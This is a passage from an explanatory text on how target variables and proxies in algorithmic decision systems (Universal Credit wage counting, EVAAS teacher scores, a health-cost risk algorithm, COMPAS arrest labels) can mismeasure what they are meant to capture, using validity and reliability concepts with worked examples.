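Passi and Barocas use "negotiation" more broadly, to include adjusting a plan to fit the data. Guerdan and colleagues likewise describe an "iterative negotiation" between what data scientists want to measure and what practical constraints allow. But a negotiation requires at least two parties who can make concessions, and working around a missing column involves only one. "Making do" would describe much of what happened at CarCorp more accurately, and it wouldn't suggest that anyone had weighed the consequences.

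This affects when an outsider could usefully step in. An ethics review at the start of the project would have approved or rejected the matching model, which CarCorp's team dropped soon afterwards without building it. Reviewers would have to look again whenever the target changes, even if the change looks like a technical convenience.

### Does this help anyone choose better?

Showing that a team could have chosen differently doesn't show what it should have chosen. Passi and Barocas end their own comparison with two principles that support different models, and they don't say which principle should take priority.

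Barocas (2019) partly defends translation in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, arguing that it gives people a chance to debate what the problem is, and that stating a goal formally can bring out the values behind it. At CarCorp, however, the team stated its goal formally and the debate still didn't happen. The chance to debate is of little use unless someone is responsible for starting the discussion.

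Telling people that these choices matter is also not enough. Black and colleagues' graduate students struggled to connect harms with causes, even straight after a lecture on how to do so. The child welfare team suggested that a risk tool disadvantaged Black communities because it recorded race in only three categories, although it is hard to see how that would produce the disparity. To fix it, the team proposed choosing the training cases at random. Black and colleagues also surveyed research on fairness in machine learning and found that most of it concerned statistical modelling, and that problem formulation was among the neglected stages.

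The 1994 discussion of Hand's paper contains some more practical suggestions. Tony Greenfield advised clients to draft their final report, including the tables they expected it to contain, before planning the research. If CarCorp had done this, somebody would have had to write down how many applicants the company would not send to any dealer. John Tukey recommended fitting several models and trying to understand why their results differ.

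When researchers can't decide between two questions, Hand proposed looking for realistic conditions under which both have the same answer. If dealers financed everybody above 500 and nobody below, matching and the threshold would select the same people, and CarCorp could have used whichever was easier. It had at least a few dealers' decisions to check this against. Where the two models disagreed, as they do about Eve and Farid, the company would have had a short list of the kinds of people whose prospects depended on its choice. It would still have had to decide whom to favour, but it would have done so knowingly.

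## How can one tell whether a target measures what it is meant to measure?

CarCorp could have compared its threshold of 500 with the few dealers' decisions it had. Agreement would have given the company some confidence in the threshold, but it wouldn't have shown that either the threshold or the decisions measured lead quality, which nobody at the company could observe. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence, and political scientists with ideology. Both fields have developed ways to support a measure of something they can't observe, and Jacobs and Wallach apply these methods to computer systems. They want the people who build a system to write down the assumptions that connect a concept to the recorded data, and to test those assumptions before anyone uses the results.

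### From the idea to the record

Height seems to need no assumptions at all, which is why Jacobs and Wallach start with it. Each reading $\hat h_n$ of a person's height equals the true height $h$ plus an error:

$$\hat h_n = h + \varepsilon_n.$$

If the errors average zero and don't depend on one another, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. If each reading is typically off by 1 cm, the mean of 25 readings will usually be off by only $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ cm. But if the first centimetre of the ruler has worn away, every reading is a centimetre too high, and so is their mean, however many readings are taken.

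Errors can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of online daters by Catalina Toma and colleagues, in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. If men add 2 cm on average and women add 0.5 cm (invented figures), an estimate of the height gap between the sexes based on dating profiles will be 1.5 cm too large, however many profiles are collected. A model trained on those profiles would learn the exaggeration too. Researchers use the term label bias for errors in labels that differ systematically between groups or kinds of case.

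With social position there is a further step, because the thing itself is out of reach. A measurement model is a stated set of assumptions linking a construct to the data from which someone infers it. Write $s$ for a person's social position, $i$ for their income and $\hat i$ for the income on record. Somebody who simply uses recorded income has assumed that

$$s = i \quad\text{and}\quad \hat i = i.$$

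The left-hand equation describes how income relates to social position, and the right-hand one describes how accurately income is recorded. Either can be false on its own. Even perfect tax records would rank the wealthy artist with a low income too low. Jacobs and Wallach mention other possible links between income and position, such as $i = 4s^2$, under which a person needs four times the income to have twice the position. Few people who use income as a proxy have considered that equation and ruled it out.

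### Two pay days in one month

The bookkeeping assumption failed in Universal Credit, the British benefit for people with low incomes or no work. This system applies a fixed formula and doesn't learn from past cases, but it too depends on a recorded quantity standing in for the one that matters. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates each award from the wages that employers report to the tax authority. It counts them over a one-month period whose start date depends on the day the person first claimed.

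Jacobs and Wallach give the example of someone who receives £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April. If both dates fall within one assessment period, the system treats the person's monthly wage as £2,000. The employer reported both payments correctly, but the data did not include the period of work that each payment covered.

The mistake doesn't cancel out over time. In 2020 the benefit fell by 63p for every pound of earnings above a "work allowance", which was £292 a month for a working parent who also received help with housing costs. If the parent's award is large enough to absorb the deductions, they come to:

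| How the system counts the wages | Deduction for month 1 | Deduction for month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000, then £1,000 | 0.63 × £708 = £446 | £446 | £892 |
| £2,000, then nothing | 0.63 × £1,708 = £1,076 | £0 | £1,076 |

The parent loses £184 for good, 63 per cent of the allowance that went unused in the month without wages. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Hardship* reports that Danielle Johnson, who worked in a school canteen, lost about £500 in 2018 because this happened to her several times. The swings from month to month also do damage. A London mother whom Human Rights Watch calls Janet got £388 in March 2020, about £1,000 less than she needed for rent, bills and her two children. She got £2,020 in April and £1,406 in May.

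Johnson and three other single mothers took the department to court. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the department argued that the regulations base earnings on the "actual amounts received in that period", and that a computer handling millions of awards needs simple inputs. It said that if officials had to decide which month a payment belonged to, they would face endless questions about cases such as a bonus for six months' work or a builder's payment in advance. The judges accepted this reading of the regulations. But they held that failing to make an exception for double monthly wages was so irrational as to be unlawful, as Osborne explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*.

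In one sense, the system measured what the regulations specified, which was the money a household received between two dates. But the benefit was supposed to respond to what the household had to live on each month, which was a different quantity.

Since 16 November 2020, officials have been able to move one of two monthly payments into a different assessment period. They do it by hand, and according to Osborne the department relies heavily on claimants to notice and report the problem. The rule covers only people paid monthly. *A better fit*, a briefing for the charity Citizens Advice by Hadfield and Ruddick-Trentmann (2025), cites the department's estimate that an extra pay day can fall into the assessment period once a year for workers paid every four weeks and four times a year for those paid weekly. One couple paid every four weeks came to the charity when their award was about to drop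 from £900 to £100. *Listen and learn*, by Clegg, Judge and colleagues (2026), compares imaginary single parents who each earn £1,200 over three months. The one paid every four weeks gets £104 less in benefit than the one on a steady monthly salary.

### Scoring teachers

Many American school districts have used "value-added" scores, which are supposed to capture how much a teacher contributes to pupils' academic progress. One widely used system is EVAAS, from the software company SAS. Its main model, for subjects with tests in consecutive grades, treats a pupil's score in a subject as

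$$\text{score} = \text{district mean} + \sum_t w_t\,\tau_t + \text{error}.$$

The sum runs over the pupil's present and past teachers in that subject. $\tau_t$ is the effect of teacher $t$ on the pupil, and $w_t$ is the share of that year's teaching time attributed to the teacher. (The mean can also be a state's instead of a district's.)

Suppose the mean is 70. Last year the pupil had a single teacher, with an effect of −4. This year a teacher with an effect of +4 takes three quarters of the lessons, and a colleague with an effect of −4 takes the rest. Leaving error aside, the pupil should score

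$$70 - 4 + (0.75 \times 4) - (0.25 \times 4) = 68.$$

The pupil is below average, but the model doesn't attribute that to the teacher who took most of this year's lessons. In practice nobody knows the effects in advance, so the software estimates them from the scores of many pupils. It treats each teacher as average until there is enough evidence otherwise, so a teacher with very few pupils usually gets a score near the middle.

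Allowing for shared lessons and earlier teachers makes the model more realistic, but other assumptions are harder to accept. The model assumes that test scores capture everything that makes a teacher effective and that, apart from random error, only teachers affect a pupil's score. The equation has no term for a private tutor, an eviction or a school with broken heating. If something like this affects one pupil's score, the effect counts as error and will tend to average out over the class. If it affects the whole class, the model will count it as part of the teacher's effect, and adding pupils from the same class won't correct the mistake.

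The model uses changes in test scores, which partly prevents pupils' backgrounds from affecting their teachers' scores. A child who starts behind and stays equally far behind does not necessarily lower the current teacher's score, but a disadvantage that slows the child's progress still can.

### Would the same teacher get the same score again?

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test–retest reliability, which means comparing measurements taken at different times. Universal Credit's developers could easily have checked this by taking one person's wages and calculating income for assessment periods with different start dates. In the example above, a period starting on 30 March gives an income of £2,000, and one starting on 1 April gives £1,000.

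In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil describes Tim Clifford, a respected New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whose value-added score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. It is very hard to believe that his teaching improved that much.

One such case can't show how reliable the scores are in general, though. Suppose the scores are percentile ranks and the correlation between teachers' scores in successive years is 0.4. If the underlying estimates follow a bell curve, a move from the 6th percentile to the 96th is about 3.3 standard deviations, while a typical year-to-year change is $\sqrt{2(1-0.4)} \approx 1.1$ standard deviations. About one teacher in 400 would then move at least that far, up or down. A large city would have many such teachers, and an author looking for a striking example would find one. To assess the measure, one needs the year-to-year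 correlation across all the teachers.

How reliable a score needs to be depends on its use. Random error largely averages out when a researcher compares thousands of teachers, so a noisy score might still show whether a training scheme works on average. A district deciding whether to dismiss Clifford has only his scores, and its decision would have depended on which year's score it used.

Two measurements can disagree even when the measure is good, because the construct may have changed. Adults shrink as they age, and teachers can improve. High reliability can also mislead, since the worn ruler gives almost the same wrong reading every time. Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between different raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. But it matters when a model's labels are people's judgements, such as the managers' ratings of salespeople, because two managers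 may rate the same person differently.

### Seven aspects of validity

A reliable measure may still capture the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support the claim that a measure captures the intended construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's classic 1955 account addressed psychological tests for which no single outcome could serve as the correct answer. They proposed judging such a test by whether its results fit a network of expected relationships. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a measure should agree with other measures of the same trait and differ from measures of other traits. Samuel Messick, most famously in a 1995 article, treated all the evidence, including the consequences of using a test, as bearing on one overall judgement of validity.

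Jacobs and Wallach draw on this work, and on ideas from education and political science, to distinguish seven aspects of validity. They stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a measure can do well on some aspects and badly on others.

| Aspect | Question to ask of a teacher's score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the score cover what effective teaching consists of? |
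| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something other than teaching? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that didn't go into it? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what we have good reason to believe about teaching? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? |

### Plausibility and coverage

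To check face validity, someone who knows the subject judges whether the results seem plausible. Value-added scores pass at first sight, because pupils' test results surely have something to do with teaching, but scores that jump from 6 to 96 do not look plausible. Coston and colleagues compare the check to a statistical hypothesis test, in which a failure counts against the measure but a pass proves very little. Almost any proxy that someone has seriously proposed will look reasonable.

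Jacobs and Wallach also treat face validity as a prerequisite for the other aspects. This seems too strict if the people judging the measure are mistaken. An accurate measure of sales ability would look wrong to managers who underrate older salespeople. An implausible result is a good reason to investigate, but sometimes the measure will turn out to be accurate.

One of the three parts of content validity is whether people agree on what the construct means. Some traditions require a single agreed meaning for content validity. Jacobs and Wallach find this impractical and ask only that the builder state which meaning the measure is meant to capture. They need this looser requirement because people understand fairness itself in conflicting ways. They regard most of the constructs in their examples as relatively uncontested, with patient benefit as a possible exception. Teacher effectiveness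 looks contested too. A parent may want a teacher who gets a bored child interested in school, while a legislator may want higher results in mathematics, and a score based on tests is closer to what the legislator wants.

The second part, substantive validity, is whether the measure includes the observable facts that belong to the construct and no others. To check this, one compares the inputs with a list of what theory or experience suggests should be there. For teachers, the list would contain much more than test results. A risk score that counts arrests fails both requirements, because it misses crimes that led to no arrest and includes false arrests. The danger is that the builder, who usually writes the list, may be tempted to leave out whatever the database doesn't contain.

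Structural validity concerns how the measure combines its inputs. EVAAS adds up the effects of successive teachers, so it gives a teacher the same effect whatever the class learned before. But the same algebra teacher may achieve much less with a class that learned no fractions last year than with a well-prepared one, and a sum can't represent that difference. A builder can test the structure by checking whether an alternative fits the data better. A better fit isn't conclusive, because the alternative may predict test scores better without representing teaching any better.

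### Comparing the score with other measures

To check convergent validity, one correlates the measure with others that already have good evidence behind them. Jacobs and Wallach say that many value-added models do badly here. They again take an example from O'Neil, Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. (They don't say whether EVAAS produced her score or Clifford's.)

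The disagreement shows that something is wrong with the score or the reviews, but not which. Between 2010 and 2015, many states passed laws requiring teacher evaluations to include objective measures such as test scores (Education Week, 2017). Legislators who distrust principals' opinions are unlikely to accept those opinions as the standard for judging the new measure. Jacobs and Wallach quote a political science paper on the general difficulty. People are sceptical of a new measure that differs from an established one, and a new measure that matches it exactly is probably unnecessary. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that a new measure should differ only slightly, and that its builder should be able to justify the differences.

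Agreement between two measures can also be misleading. Two risk scores that both use arrests in place of crimes will correlate strongly, so each will make the other look sound. Coston and colleagues likewise warn about any comparison between measures with similar limitations. A comparison with a measure that has a different source of error is therefore better. For a score based on tests, lesson observations by someone who doesn't know the test results would be more informative than a second test.

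Testing for discriminant validity means checking whether a measure captures something other than what was intended. Coston and colleagues mention tests of social intelligence, which correlate so highly with measures of mental alertness that researchers have struggled to show that they measure anything separate. The check compares the observed correlations with those one would expect if the measure were sound. The expected correlation is often not zero. For example, a measure of social position in the United States that had no correlation with race would be suspicious, because of historical inequalities. Statisticians can turn the comparison into a formal test, but someone still has to decide how large a correlation to expect.

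Jacobs and Wallach cite work by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger, who found that EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils, English learners and pupils in special education. The score may partly measure who the pupils are, or more effective teachers may tend to work elsewhere, in which case the score reflects a real difference in teaching. Jacobs and Wallach consider bias and structural inequality "far more likely", but the correlation alone fits both explanations. The first has some support, because the model has no term for hardships that slow the progress of a whole class. Teachers who change schools would provide better evidence. If their scores fell when they moved to a poorer school and rose again when they left, differences between teachers would be a poor explanation.

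### Prediction, and why it differs from accuracy

A test of predictive validity compares the measure, which may be the label $y$ or a model's prediction $f(x)$, with some other fact $z$ that should be related to the construct but was not used to produce the measure. It is easy to confuse predictive validity with held-out accuracy, which compares $f(x)$ with $y$.

Suppose a district trains a model to forecast each teacher's value-added score for next year, and the forecasts correlate at 0.9 with the actual scores. Someone then follows the pupils for several years and finds that those who had high-scoring teachers are no more likely than similar pupils to pass later courses in the same subject. The forecasts are as accurate as before, but the district has less reason to care about the scores.

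Coston and colleagues describe a check of this kind that was done on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child abuse or neglect by the risk that the child will later be removed from home. Removal is an official decision, and the tool's users presumably care more about harm to the child. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children with high scores were also at higher risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay for an injury, and argued from this that removal is a reasonable proxy for harm.

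This is useful evidence, because hospital records come from people other than the officials who remove children. But if poverty makes both removal and injury more likely, a score that mostly tracked poverty would pass the same check. Comparing families with similar incomes would help show whether the score tracks more than poverty. The check also covers only part of what "harm" means, because neglect often causes no injury that would put a child in hospital.

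Coston and colleagues define predictive validity by reference to later events. Jacobs and Wallach also allow earlier or simultaneous facts, provided they weren't used to construct the measure. This makes the check much more practical, since a builder can compare a proposed measure of medical need with patients' existing illnesses without waiting years for an outcome.

Hypothesis validity concerns whether a measure supports substantial claims about the construct that there is already good reason to believe. For example, researchers have repeatedly found that people with lower social position have worse health. Income, used as a measure of social position, will mostly reproduce this result, with exceptions such as students from wealthy families, who have low incomes and good health. These exceptions suggest that the measure should include family wealth. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the boundary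 between hypothesis validity and predictive validity is unclear, and some traditions merge the two.

They think it extremely unlikely that value-added scores as variable as Clifford's would support most interesting hypotheses about teaching. That goes too far if the variability is random, because averaging over many teachers can reveal a pattern that no single score shows. The objection is stronger if the errors are systematic. The check can also mislead because the hypothesis itself may be false, and a researcher who rejects every measure that contradicts it will never find that out.

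### What happens when people use the score

Assessing consequential validity means examining how a measure affects people and institutions, and whether those effects are acceptable. Jacobs and Wallach report that districts used value-added scores to distribute resources and decide whether teachers kept their jobs, often with no way to contest a score. Schools responded by manipulating the scores, and teachers narrowed their lessons to what the test covered.

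These are reasons against a policy, but they also bear on what the score measures, because teaching to the test changes the relationship between scores and learning. A rise in results that once indicated better teaching may now indicate more practice with the exam format. Evidence of validity from before a district tied jobs to the score may therefore no longer hold, and somebody has to collect new evidence.

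Consequences are also hard to attribute. If good teachers leave a district after it introduces the scores, the cause may be the scores or pay, and comparing the district with similar ones that didn't adopt the scores would give better evidence than the departures alone. Even with that evidence, people can disagree about whether a consequence is bad, since some will see the departure of low-scoring teachers as the purpose of the policy.

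### What Houston did with its scores

Courthouse News reports that the Houston school district licensed EVAAS in 2011. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage, the district changed its rules so that it could end a teacher's employment for poor value-added results, and set goals for removing teachers whom EVAAS rated ineffective. SAS treated its code, equations and underlying data as trade secrets. The district didn't audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own.

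The teachers' union and a group of teachers sued in federal court. The judge's opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* describes a tension between a company's understandable secrecy about its algorithm and the constitutional protection against mistaken or unfair job loss. In May 2017 the judge ruled on the district's attempt to end the case before trial and allowed the case to continue. The two sides settled in October, so there was no trial.

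According to Education Week, the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as grounds for dismissal. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said that in practice this ended such dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. One plaintiff, Daniel Santos, was an award-winning teacher whom EVAAS had rated ineffective.

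The settlement bound only Houston, and it dealt with whether teachers could verify their scores. Verification would catch a faulty calculation or a pupil listed under the wrong teacher, but it would not show that the score measures effective teaching. A teacher could reproduce the whole EVAAS calculation, and the score could still be low because the class had spent the winter in an unheated room.

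A state court in another case required more. The National Education Policy Center reports that the court barred the state from imposing consequences on teachers until the state proved that its value-added system was, among other things, reliable, valid and fair. By the time of the Houston ruling, the hearing on that evidence had been postponed repeatedly and the ban was still in force.

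## What goes wrong when health costs stand in for need, and arrests for crime?

Checking whether a target measures what was meant requires evidence that wasn't used to make the target, and some institutions have much more of this evidence than others. A hospital that predicts its patients' costs also has their diagnoses and blood tests, while a court that predicts new arrests knows very little about the crimes for which nobody was arrested.

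### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. This care is expensive, so hospitals and insurers rely on commercial software to decide which patients to consider for it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest.

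Ideally, a hospital would know how much each patient would gain from the programme. That is hard to estimate, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the extra nurse. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, and try to predict need. The software's developer chose the next year's total medical spending as the target variable. The software predicted it from the previous year's insurance claims, using features that included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

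Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sicker patients get more care on average, insurance claims record spending well, and the programmes exist partly to save money. It was also the usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### The same score, but sicker patients

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a difference of about 30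 per cent in death rates.

Comparing only average scores and costs would not have revealed this. The average Black patient had a slightly higher score than the average white patient (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and higher costs ($8,442 a year against $7,540). But the average Black patient also had more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20), so a score that tracked illness would have shown a much wider gap.

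Checking the model against its own target, spending, would not have caught the problem either, because Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Spending understated how sick Black patients were. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients. Some of that gap reflects which illnesses people had, but $1,144 remained when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. The system also spent less on specialists and inpatient surgery for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect for people who get treatment late.

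Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, because all these patients were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on other barriers to care. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic, take time off work or find child care. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Obermeyer and colleagues don't establish how much each barrier contributes to the gap.

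Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but one can't easily take time off work and sees a doctor half as often. An accurate forecast of spending will rank that patient lower. Improving the forecast won't fix this, because the patient really will cost less.

### What a different target would have done

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the software automatically put forward. The researchers simulated what that share would be without the gap in illness. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5 per cent.

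A hospital couldn't reach that figure merely by choosing a better target, though. The simulation used the illnesses patients actually had in the year being predicted, which a hospital can't know in advance. The researchers also trained three models themselves, which give a fairer guide to what the choice of target can achieve. They trained each model on the same features and two thirds of the data, then tested it on the remaining third. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores from each model.

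| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding what it was trained to find, but the differences are modest. Selecting patients for chronic illness instead of cost lowers their share of all costs only from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent, and nearly doubles the share who are Black. Avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays, are also a reasonable target, because the evidence suggests that care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

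Once they had their results, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the features and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The experiment used existing records. The paper describes putting the change into practice as a goal and doesn't report whether any patient's health improved.

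The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It gives mild and severe conditions the same weight and includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on biased data and European law, points out that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. A model trained on diagnoses would still overlook some of the people the cost model overlooked. But underdiagnosis would hide illness mostly among patients with worse access, so the true gap between Black and white patients was probably wider than the study found.

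### Combining several targets

A hospital can combine the three targets instead of picking one. Watson-Daniels and colleagues varied the weight given to each target, using a partly synthetic version of the same records that Obermeyer's team had published. Selection depended on the weights for nearly 5 per cent of patients, which is a lot for a programme that automatically takes only the top 3 per cent. By comparison, swapping between similar models of a single target changed slightly over 2 per cent of decisions for total costs and just over 1 per cent for chronic conditions.

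When the programme had room for a tenth of the patients, more than half of the places went to the same patients whatever the weights. A hospital could enrol those patients with some confidence and deliberate only about the rest.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. They found 5 per cent on total costs, zero on avoidable costs and 95 per cent on chronic conditions, which is very close to predicting chronic conditions alone. Combining targets can help more when they favour opposite groups. In another experiment, with constructed data, one target favoured younger patients and the other older ones, while the disadvantaged group was mostly middle-aged. A mixture of the two selected more of that group than either target did alone.

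The manufacturer's experiment combined the outcomes before training a model, whereas Watson-Daniels and colleagues combined the predictions afterwards. For ordinary linear regression the order makes no difference. The predictions are then $My$, where $y$ is the column of labels and the matrix $M$ depends only on the features, so for two targets $y_1$ and $y_2$ and a weight $\alpha$,

$$M\bigl(\alpha y_1 + (1-\alpha) y_2\bigr) = \alpha M y_1 + (1-\alpha) M y_2.$$

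With more complicated models the two approaches can select different people.

### When an arrest counts as a crime

Courts and parole boards across the United States use scores meant to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. COMPAS, one of the best known, rates defendants from 1 to 10 using their criminal history, their associates, their involvement with drugs and early signs of delinquency. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years".

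An invented example shows how this can produce label bias. Two groups reoffend at the same rate, but the police catch offenders in group B more often. For simplicity, each offender commits one offence and the police never arrest an innocent person.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 20% | 20% |
| Offences that lead to an arrest | 30% | 50% |
| People with a new arrest | 6% | 10% |

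A model that predicts arrest perfectly will rate group B as $10/6 \approx 1.67$ times as risky as group A, although the two are equally likely to offend. If the model's only input is a person's group, and a court detains everyone with a predicted risk above 8 per cent, the court will detain all of group B and none of group A. The model's predictions will still be accurate when tested on new arrests.

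Arrests distort the ranking here because they miss more offences in one group than in the other, just as health spending reflected less of the illness of Black patients. Arrests also miss most offences overall, but that alone would not distort the ranking. If the police caught 30 per cent of offenders in both groups, both would have an arrest rate of 6 per cent and the model would correctly rate them as equal.

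The distortion also shrinks when people offend repeatedly, so arrest is a better proxy for persistent offending than for a single offence. Suppose each offender commits five offences, and each offence carries a 30 per cent chance of arrest in group A and a 50 per cent chance in group B. The chance of at least one arrest is then $1-0.7^5 \approx 83$ per cent in group A and $1-0.5^5 \approx 97$ per cent in group B, so group B looks only about 1.16 times as risky.

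A court can't tell from arrest records which situation it is in. Arrest rates of 6 and 10 per cent would also result if 12 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B reoffended and the police caught half the offenders in each. Group B really would then be 1.67 times as risky. To tell the two cases apart, the court would need to know how often offences lead to arrest.

### Race and arrests for violent crime

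There is ample evidence that members of racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offences, where the police go looking for offenders. Researchers who test risk scores have therefore often used arrests for violent crime, which they regard as less biased. Police have less discretion over violent crimes, and the racial mix of the people they arrest for them roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys.

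Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, put this assumption to the test. They used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. The records included the offender's race whether or not the police made an arrest. These are the shares of incidents that ended in an arrest:

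| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, then, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. If these figures held for all offences, Black offenders would be in the position of group A, and a score trained on arrests would understate their risk compared with that of white offenders, whereas the usual concern is that such scores overstate it.

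Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each place the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, yet pooling the two places produces a gap of 15 percentage points. A model trained on arrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk of people in Memphis, whatever their race. Some of the gap remains within individual police agencies, mostly in the same direction.

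A low arrest rate hardly benefits Black residents, since most of these crimes have a victim of the same race as the offender. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that people mistreated by the police may be less willing to help them. The study found almost no relationship between the share of offenders who were Black and the number of officers per incident. This is evidence against a simple shortage of officers, but it doesn't rule out less effort on each case. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

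The researchers also tried to isolate the role of race by accounting for injuries, weapons, the relationship between victim and offender, and other circumstances. When the victim was white, white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested, but this association was weaker and sometimes reversed when the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that a single figure for the "effect" of race would be misleading.

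These records also have a serious gap, because they cover only crimes known to the police. A national survey of victims found that people reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019. Some police agencies may also leave out incidents that didn't end in an arrest, and the data mostly count Hispanic people as white. So the study can't supply the true arrest rates needed to correct a risk score, but it does show that those rates vary too much between places and offences for one simple correction to work.

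COMPAS counts arrests of every kind, so it mixes drug arrests, which probably overstate offending by Black people relative to white people, with assault arrests, which may understate it. Which error is larger depends on the local police and the mix of offences.

### Does making a risk score fairer make it less accurate?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that limiting the racial gap in risk scores could make the scores better at predicting crime, even if it made them worse at predicting arrest. Critics often object that limiting the gap would make the scores less accurate and so endanger the public, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say this accuracy is measured against biased arrest records. Using the public COMPAS data, they report that models of this type amplify the racial bias already in the records.

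The two-group example shows when this would be true. The table gives the average squared error for a model that predicts arrest rates correctly and for one forced to give both groups the same score. It assumes the groups are equally large.

| Scores for A and B | Error against arrests | Error against offences if both groups reoffend at 20% | Error against offences if they reoffend at 12% and 20% |
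|---|---|---|---|
| 6% and 10% | 0.0732 | 0.1748 | 0.1396 |
| 8% and 8% | 0.0736 | 0.1744 | 0.1408 |

Measured against arrests, equal scores are slightly worse. Measured against offences, they are slightly better if the groups offend equally and worse if they don't. (The errors against offences are large throughout because the scores are on the scale of arrests, and most offenders aren't caught.)

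The argument therefore depends on how often each group offends. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable data on who commits crimes doesn't exist. This is too strong for violent crime, given the victim surveys that Fogliato and colleagues cite, though those surveys don't cover drug offences. Fogliato and colleagues warn that correcting a score without understanding how offending relates to arrest could make its bias worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that predicting arrests less accurately doesn't prove that public safety has suffered, but it also doesn't prove that safety has improved.

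Biased labels can also mislead a builder about which features to use. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) sets out an example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), in which arrests depend on both a person's behaviour and their neighbourhood. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Let $u$ be how much a person offends, $x$ how heavily the police patrol the neighbourhood, and $y$ the number of arrests, all measured relative to the average, with

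$$y = u + x + \text{chance}.$$

Suppose that offending is unrelated to $x$, and that half of any unexplained difference in arrests reflects behaviour and half is luck. The best estimate of past offending is then $0.5(y-x)$. If 80 per cent of a person's difference from the average persists, the best forecasts for the next period are

$$\text{offending} = 0.4y - 0.4x, \qquad \text{arrests} = 0.4y + 0.6x.$$

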